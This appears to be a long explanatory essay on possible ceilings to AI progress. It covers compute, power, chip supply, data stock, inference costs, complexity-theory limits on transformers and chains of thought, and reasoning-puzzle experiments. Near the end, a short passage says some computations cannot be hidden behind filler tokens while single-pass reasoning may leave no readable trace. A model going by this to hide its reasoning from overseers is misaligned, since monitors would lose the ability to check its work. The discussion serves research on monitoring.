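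A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need ten times as many batches. It would also have about 2.2 times as many layers if depth grows with the cube root of size, as Epoch AI assumed. The run would therefore take at least 21 times as long, or about 16 years, however many chips it used.

Slower links between servers lower the limit. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated 400 microseconds per layer and a maximum of 7 × 10³⁰ operations. That is still 35 times the projected 2030 run. Engineers might raise the limit with more direct connections between chips, bigger servers or networks with fewer layers.

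### The minimum energy of computation

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

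The real gap is smaller because one multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, a round number chosen for illustration, chips still use about 240,000 times the theoretical minimum energy. Training Grok 4 would take about 97 gigawatt-hours at the H100's peak efficiency, but only about 400 kilowatt-hours at that minimum, which is what an average American household uses in two weeks. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of training chips had improved by about 28 per cent a year since 2010. At that pace, chips would need 50 years to close the gap, and conventional transistors will probably run into other obstacles first. The limit also applies only to irreversible computation. A machine that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less energy, though nobody trains models on one.

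### How the estimate looks in 2026

In some respects, construction has gone faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it thought sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and xAI's Colossus 2 at 946. These figures count only the computing hardware, and about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 gigawatts, but they serve rival companies, and a 6-gigawatt training run would still need far more power than any one of them could supply. In a later projection with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

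Chip supply has also kept up. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2024 estimate had implied growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, based on the assumption that each generation of chips would be faster as well as more numerous. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory did turn out to be the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

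Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by early 2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's central assumption in 2024 was that a company could put 26 per cent of the total into one training run. That share would be about 150 million, more than the 100 million Epoch AI projected.

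This 2.5-fold growth is slower than the fourfold growth in the largest runs that the estimate set out to test. Developers have made up the difference partly by training for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for over a year ends up with a model built on outdated methods. Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so taking all of it would multiply their compute by three to five. After that one-time gain, the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI considers this difficult without dramatic economic changes, since spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year (*Frontier labs don't use most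 AI compute*).

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency similarly warned that slow grid connections and shortages of equipment such as transformers could delay new data centres. It projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. A 6-gigawatt run lasting 300 days would use 43 terawatt-hours, or about 4.6 per cent of that total. On these figures, the world will have enough electricity for the run, and the harder problem is delivering it to one company's chips.

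### Who pays

Money may run out before any of these supplies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems and found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading ones both doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. After five more doublings, the leading system in 2030 would cost $224 billion and need 9.6 gigawatts, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's separate calculation.

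Companies are already straining to pay for AI infrastructure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the same quarter. Three more years at that rate of growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year.

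Whether investors would pay this depends on what they expect AI to earn. Epoch AI points out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so a system that could replace much of their labour might justify trillions in investment. But the argument is circular as a forecast, because investors must believe in such a system before the training run that is supposed to produce it. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, still finds that the trends can continue to 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

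A developer may also stop scaling one stage of training because it sees a better use for the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. OpenAI broke the pattern after the larger GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. Someone looking only at the size of pretraining runs could have mistaken this business decision for a physical ceiling.

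### How much text there is

In a talk in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. If a developer follows the Chinchilla results and uses 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3 × D², where D is the number of tokens. A limited stock of text therefore limits how much compute is worth using in a training run.

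Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, some 30 times the largest training sets known in 2024. By the formula, the largest run this text could support would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations, less than half the projected 2030 run. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens, counting only collections already compiled, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private data included. Because compute depends on the square of the number of tokens, this 30-fold range implies a 900-fold range for the largest run, from 3 × 10²⁷ operations, only six times Grok 4's compute, to 2.7 × 10³⁰.

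Developers have several ways around the limit, and the simplest is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit faded after that. Four passes over the web would raise the limit sixteenfold, to about 10³⁰ operations.

Images and video could add more data. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. But its plausible range for the conversion was 2 to 290 tokens, and it's unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from video. This uncertainty accounts for much of the width of the data range in the table.

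Models can also write their own training text. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with computer programs that must pass a test, because a developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a new model on text from an older one that had been trained with a tenth of the compute. If the older model uses ten times as much compute on each answer, by reasoning step by step, its answers may match the quality expected of the new model. Generating the training text would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total would double. This was speculative in 2024, when nobody had shown it working for the pretraining of a leading model. Training on model-written text can also make later models worse, a problem known as model collapse, if the checks let too many errors through.

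RL depends even less on the stock of human text, since the model learns from its own attempts at problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go without studying any human games. For language models, the scarce resource becomes good problems with reliable ways to grade the answers. No one has estimated how many such problems developers can make, so the data ceiling applies much more clearly to pretraining on human text than to training as a whole.

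### The dispute over inference costs

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for inference each time someone uses the model. If recent progress came mainly from longer chains of thought, further progress could make models too expensive to use long before training reached any limit.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer output. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when the two were compared at the same output length. The other 28 points, or 82 per cent of the gain, came from writing up to 30 times as much. On two other tests, longer output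 accounted for 63 and 92 per cent of the gain. The result covers one pair of models, and Ord noted that the effect of further reinforcement learning might differ.

Ord then asked what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* he used data from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. He put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, but far more on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, though he warned that the prices for OpenAI's models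 were estimates and might be several times too high.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagreed in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), which separates two reasons why a model's bill might rise. Suppose one model spends $4 on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor spends $8 on a two-hour task. If the person earns $120 an hour, both models cost about 3 per cent of the human price, and developers could repeat such a gain many times. Progress is unsustainable only if it comes from spending a growing share of what a person would cost. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts used invented numbers, so they clarified what to measure but did not settle whether progress is sustainable.

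METR's records of individual tasks support Redwood's position. On successful tasks near each model's time horizon, leading models cost roughly 3 per cent of what a human would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Ord's figures are higher because he divided the budget a model needs to reach its horizon by the length of that horizon, and that budget also covers much longer tasks that help raise the average. The lower figure is also biased, since models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them, but this would affect the trend only if the bias had grown over time.

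Prices also fall after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that solved about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the cost of real work could fall more slowly. High inference costs are therefore more likely to delay the wide use of a new ability than to prevent it.

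### Why a compute ceiling is not a capability ceiling

The limits set by power, chips, data and latency are each estimated as a range of operations, but the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. If training runs stopped growing at 2 × 10²⁹ operations and this rate continued for three years, the last run would match one using about 23 times as many operations with the first run's algorithms. The same chips can also do more work when running trained models. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, while the raw computing power used for it grew 2.6-fold.

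A developer who can't train a larger model can also spend more on inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that matching the performance of a model trained with ten times the compute takes about 25 times as much inference. Gains from longer answers also level off, so the best results still require large training runs.

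Efficiency gains might also slow if compute stopped growing, because some of the largest past improvements, such as the transformer, help more at larger scales. Developers would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. No one has measured how much of the eight-month halving would continue with a fixed supply of compute, because the supply has grown throughout the period researchers have studied.

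## The view that transformers have limits that can be proved

Money, time or a better training method can raise any of the resource ceilings, but a mathematical limit on the transformer itself would hold however much compute a developer bought. Theorists have proved several such limits by comparing transformers with circuits, a standard mathematical model of parallel computation. Some are surprising because they concern tasks that a patient child can do. Most of the disagreement is about how much these limits matter for the systems people use.

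### Why one pass has a fixed depth

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates all the lists. Attention first gives each token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with the most weight on those that match it best. A small network then transforms each list separately. A layer can process all the tokens at the same time, so transformers run efficiently on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

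The layers still run in order, and their number doesn't depend on the input. Llama 3.1 405B uses the same 126 layers for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of a hundred thousand. A longer prompt requires more arithmetic, but the model does the extra arithmetic in parallel. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, the model has only 126 layers to finish it before it must produce a token.

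Tracking cups is a good example. Five identical cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two of the positions:

- at the start: A B C D E
- after swapping positions 1 and 3: C B A D E
- after swapping positions 3 and 5: C B E D A
- after swapping positions 2 and 4: C D E B A

The task is to give the arrangement of the cups after n swaps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version with balls to illustrate state tracking, which means keeping up with something that changes step by step. Following a computer program or a long story can pose the same problem, and so can following a chess game if the record gives only the starting and target square of each move. The paper translates rearrangements of five objects into chess moves that rearrange five pieces in the same way, so a model that could always work out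 the final board could also track the cups.

### What one pass can compute

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. This measures how long the computation takes when gates that don't depend on each other work at the same time. Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits or computers that can solve them:

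- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, but a gate can take any number of inputs and check, for example, whether most of them are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, with at most two inputs per gate. Doubling the input adds only a few levels of gates.
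- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0, so the class is not trivial.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof applies to networks whose internal numbers have a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the length of the text. At that precision, a single number can record a position in the text but cannot store the whole text.

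The proof converts the transformer into a circuit. Suppose the text has n = 1,024 tokens and the list of numbers at each position takes up 20 bits, which is twice log₂ n. A function of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs, or n², so a circuit can store all the answers in a table with n² rows and look one up in three levels of gates. Comparing two positions takes a table of n⁴ rows, which is still a fixed power of n. Attention also requires adding up numbers from all n positions, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of levels, s. Each layer needs three look-ups and two sums, or 9 + 2s levels, so a transformer with d layers needs 3 + (9 + 2s)d levels. This depth doesn't depend on n, so the circuit is in TC0.

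To conclude that a transformer can't track the cups in one pass, one must also show that the task is outside TC0. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so the task is outside TC0 unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Five is the threshold because rearrangements of four or fewer objects break down into simpler pieces that fixed-depth circuits can handle. With two cups, for instance, it only matters whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

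Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. Even whether TC0 equals P is an open question, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026). The claim that one pass can't track the cups is therefore a very plausible conjecture, not a theorem. Most of the specific impossibility claims in this literature, such as the one about evaluating long logical formulas, have the same status.

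At least one proof that transformers cannot solve a problem relies on no unproven conjecture. The problem is computing the permanent of a square table of numbers, which means taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. A 20-by-20 table has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the strictest version of TC0, and David Chiang has since shown that transformers belong inside that version. But nobody knows a fast exact method for computing large permanents on any computer, so this is hardly a weakness of transformers in particular.

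The TC0 limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later proved this for state-space models such as Mamba, which some researchers had expected to track state better. In their experiments, with a fixed number of layers, neither these models nor transformers learned to track five objects as sequences grew longer. A recurrent network, an older design that updates a running summary after every token, learned the task with one layer. Recurrent networks are harder to train at scale because each update has to wait for the one before.

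### How many layers the cups need

The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, but a fixed number of layers can handle very long sequences. Grouping the swaps differently doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same, so a layer can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it also merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next layer merges the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging, and a million take 20. At one round per layer, 126 layers would be enough for 2¹²⁶ swaps, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷. The network would still fail on longer sequences, but those are too long for anyone to write down.

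Trained models do something like this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track rearrangements and then examined their internal numbers. The models had learned to merge rearrangements in groups that doubled in length from layer to layer. The researchers found no evidence that the models followed the rearrangements one at a time.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a similar count for another task that is probably outside TC0, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Its construction uses 18 + 2 log₂ n layers for n points, so 38 layers are enough for 1,024 points and 58 for about a million, given enough blank positions to hold intermediate results. A mathematician chose the parameters, and training might not find them. Still, the number of layers alone does not prevent transformers from solving such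 tasks at the sizes people usually care about.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next pass only has to apply the next swap to the latest arrangement. Five cups have 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, however long the sequence is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the benefit depends on the length of the chain. The table combines its results with later ones, for an input of n tokens and a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

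| Tokens written before the answer | When n = 1,000 | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Cup tracking, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Proportional to n² | about 1 million | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
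| Up to any fixed power of n | depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives the argument. If every token is a 0 or a 1 and n is 1,024, a chain of 10 tokens can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can test them all in parallel and use the one the transformer would have written. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still a fixed power of n. A chain of 1,000 binary tokens can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, too many to test this way.

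To prove the result on P, Merrill and Sabharwal made the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads or changes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves and retrieves the last token written at that position. A computation of t steps therefore takes a chain of about t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length can't solve anything outside P.

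These proofs use somewhat idealised transformers, whose attention averages only over the best-matching positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a 2026 result extends the last row of the table to softmax attention, which real models use. P also allows very long computations. For a 1,000-token input, a chain of n³ tokens would be a billion tokens long, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

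Experiments broadly support this view. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Without a chain of thought, the models needed a great many layers or failed, but a few layers were enough when they used one.

### How short a chain can be

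Chains of thought cost money, so developers would like to shorten them. For some problems there is a limit to this. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved how the minimum length must grow with the size of the input:

- **Parity**, or whether a string of N bits contains an even number of 1s, needs a chain proportional to N.
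- **Multiplication** of two N-digit binary numbers needs a chain at least proportional to N, and they found one proportional to N log N.
- **The median** of N numbers needs a chain proportional to N.
- **Finding a path** in a network of one-way links needs a chain proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million steps with the method taught in schools and 10,000 with their method, and no method can take fewer than 1,000.

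These bounds assume hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one position and never averages, but they don't rely on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that each number inside the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of thought is short, also fixing the few bits that each of its tokens depends on determines the whole chain and the answer, while most of the input can still vary. The parity of a string isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so a short chain can't compute it.

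In experiments by Amiri and colleagues with strings of up to 500 bits, models learned parity when the chain of thought gave the running result after every bit, or after every two or three, but not when it did so much less often. They also tested two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, and found that their chains of thought grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The bounds may not apply to deployed models, because attention in those models can average, which makes counting easier. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn much shorter chains. The bounds also describe the worst case, and typical inputs may need shorter chains.

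### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A chain of thought is slow because the model must generate its tokens one at a time. One alternative is to add blank tokens, also called pause tokens or padding, after the prompt. The model can process all of them at once and use their positions as working space.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that blank tokens let low-precision transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. However, the tokens make the computation wider but not deeper. With logarithmic precision and polynomially many blank tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. Blank tokens alone should therefore not be enough to track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

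The evidence on whether blank tokens help transformers compute parity is mixed. London and Kanade's two-layer models learned parity with blank tokens but apparently not without them. Amiri and colleagues found that a chain of dots helped much less than a real chain of thought. They also proved that a transformer with hard attention would need a number of dots that grows faster than any fixed power of the input length. The theoretical results are compatible, because London and Kanade's transformers can add up information from many positions and transformers with hard attention can't.

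A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, gains depth. It could track a thousand swaps in about 10 repetitions by merging them in pairs, while a chain of thought would need a thousand arrangements. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows more generally that the number of loops grows with the depth of a computation, while the number of written steps grows with its size. The paper also reports earlier work showing that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations.

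Merrill and Sabharwal found that transformers with blank tokens and a number of loops that grows as a fixed power of log n can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve quickly. Most theorists expect some problems in P to lie outside NC, and those would still need many loops or a long chain of thought. Loops also have less room for intermediate results because they don't lengthen the text, and Xu and Sato show that a chain of thought has an advantage on some tasks that involve random sampling. Engineers therefore have reasons to combine the methods. These results also show that a limit on one version of the transformer can easily not apply to the next.

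### What transformers can express and what they learn

All of these results are about what a transformer can compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. Parity is in TC0, and researchers have constructed transformers that compute it without a chain of thought, but ordinary training on long strings consistently fails. Amiri and colleagues cite an explanation by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. Changing any single bit changes the parity, and a transformer can be that sensitive only if its parameters are so finely tuned that a slight change to them ruins the result. Training rarely settles on such parameters.

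A model can also learn one method when it could have learned a better one. In experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas, some models first worked out whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which cuts the 120 possible arrangements of five objects to 60, and then used merging to find the correct one. This shortcut sometimes made them less accurate on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, but the researchers could influence this by first training the model on a different task.

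*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that transformers learn a general method for finding paths only when trained on the right data. In its analysis, each added layer triples the length of the paths a transformer can follow, so a transformer with five layers can follow paths of up to 243 steps.

### Inputs longer than those in training

A model that has learned to write a correct chain of thought for 30 swaps may not be able to continue it for 60. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, any problem whose chain is certain to carry over to longer inputs is in TC0. A chain of thought can express solutions to harder problems, but under these conditions a model trained on short examples of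 them is not guaranteed to get long ones right.

The trouble comes from two operations, copying long strings accurately and finding the most recent of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues avoid the first problem by giving every item in the input its own label, like a line number, so the vocabulary grows with the input. They avoid the second by recording changes instead of values. If a bit has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, its value must now be 1, and the model can work this out by counting entries, without finding the last one. They proved that, with both devices, an idealised learner can extend a chain for any computation to longer inputs, and that the length of the chain stays proportional to the running time plus the length of the input.

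They also trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sequences of up to 30 or 50 items. On parity, recording changes let the models handle inputs twice as long as any in training, while an ordinary chain failed at that length. On rearrangements of five objects, labels alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Labels in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, particularly on longer inputs.

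The theorem concerns an idealised training procedure, and the experiments used small models or fairly old ones. Every real model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Kraus and colleagues point out that half as many labels as the window has tokens would be enough, so a fixed vocabulary could contain them all. Developers can therefore mostly get around the barrier by changing the format of the chain. The barrier is still a good reason to doubt that a model's success on short problems will continue on long ones.

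### Limits on every computer

Some limits apply to every architecture. Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. It follows that no program can decide in every case whether another will ever delete a file or send an email. A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything a computer can, so it has these limits too, and its chain of thought may never end.

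Other problems take too long to solve. In satisfiability, the task is to decide whether some combination of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. If P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, then no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every case. The same limit holds for n-by-n chess without any unproved assumption, because that problem is known to lie outside P.

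Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because formulas from real designs have structure that a program can exploit. Chess programs beat every human player without playing perfectly. No general method can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, but people and computers keep proving particular ones.

### Whether the theorems apply to deployed systems

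A model can fail at a task like those in the theorems for a different reason. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on 100 short videos in which three identical cups or cards changed places five times. All the existing models tested scored close to chance (one in three), including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 34 per cent. Liu and Lee connect this result to the theorem about five objects. But tracking three objects is in TC0, and five swaps are very few for a network with dozens of layers. Gemini often wrote out a plausible sequence of swaps that didn't match the video, which suggests that the main problem was perception. After Liu and Lee trained another model, Molmo2, to write down where the objects went, it scored above 90 per cent. Failures in puzzle experiments on reasoning models also need to be checked for other causes before anyone treats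 them as evidence of an architectural limit.

Deployed systems also fall outside the TC0 theorem's conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal state that it doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output, which every chatbot does. Many systems can also write and run programs. A few lines of Python can track five cups through a million swaps, and the model only has to write those lines correctly. Even without running code, a model can save its results outside the context window. If each swap and the resulting arrangement take 10 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens has room for about 25,000 swaps. A system can track more if it can save the latest arrangement to a file and continue with an empty window.

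None of these theorems has yet shown that any practical ability is out of reach for deployed systems with a chain of thought and tools. Each theorem concerns a single pass, depends on a restricted kind of attention or training, or applies equally to every computer. They have therefore been of little use for predicting a ceiling on AI.

The theorems are more useful for predicting how much computation a task needs. If a task needs many dependent steps, a model will have to write them down, run more layers or hand the work to a program, and training it to answer more briefly will eventually make it less reliable. The bounds also matter for people who monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues argue that some computations can't be hidden behind meaningless filler tokens and have to leave traces in the text, although the proof doesn't guarantee that a person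 could understand those traces. Computations that fit into a single pass need not leave any trace, and in a model with more than a hundred layers, they may include a good deal of reasoning.

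## The view that tests have already found a ceiling

Theorems about transformers leave out most of what shapes a real model, including its training data and the kind of answers its developers rewarded. Researchers can account for all of this by giving trained models harder and harder versions of one task and recording where they start to fail. Some believe that such experiments have already found the limit of present methods. But a model can fail a test for many reasons, and several of them affected the best-known experiment.

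### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are models trained with RL to write a long chain of thought. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the problems during training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The team therefore chose four puzzles whose difficulty it could raise one step at a time, and wrote programs to check every move.

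- In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to the third. Only the top disk of a peg can move, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it.
- In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
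- In river crossing, n actors and their n agents have to share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

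On the easiest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead as the puzzles got harder, and then the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. It collapsed on puzzles that take far fewer moves in checker jumping, at about four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in river crossing, mostly at three pairs (11 moves).

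The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, although most models had plenty of their budget left. Even when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models collapsed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

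### Answers that don't fit and puzzles with no solution

Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the tests. One objection concerned the length of the answers. A 15-disk solution takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens hold about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. Apple's prompt also told the models to write the complete list of moves in both their chain of thought and their final answer, so even 12 disks would need about 82,000 tokens. No model could have passed such a case, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the cases above 12 disks.

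The length limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where two complete lists take only about 5,000 tokens. With eight disks, the models also typically made their first error early, at around move 40 of 255.

The other objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so no model could have solved those cases. The revised study uses five pairs or fewer, but it still includes failures at three pairs, which can be solved. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suspect that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings. Developers can supply more examples, so this puzzle is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier.

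### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden collapse can also come from a small, steady error rate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution. It will then solve the Tower of Hanoi 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 28 per cent with seven, 8 per cent with eight, and almost never with ten. A chart of accuracy against the number of disks will appear to show a sudden collapse even though the model's error rate per move stays the same.

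This explains only part of Apple's result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 95 per cent of the time, it made a mistake on about one move in 600, and at that rate it would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about two thirds of the time. But it nearly always failed with eight disks, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether chance caused the failures, since a model that picks tokens according to their probabilities will occasionally make an unlikely wrong move. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, which it had previously solved 18 per cent of the time.

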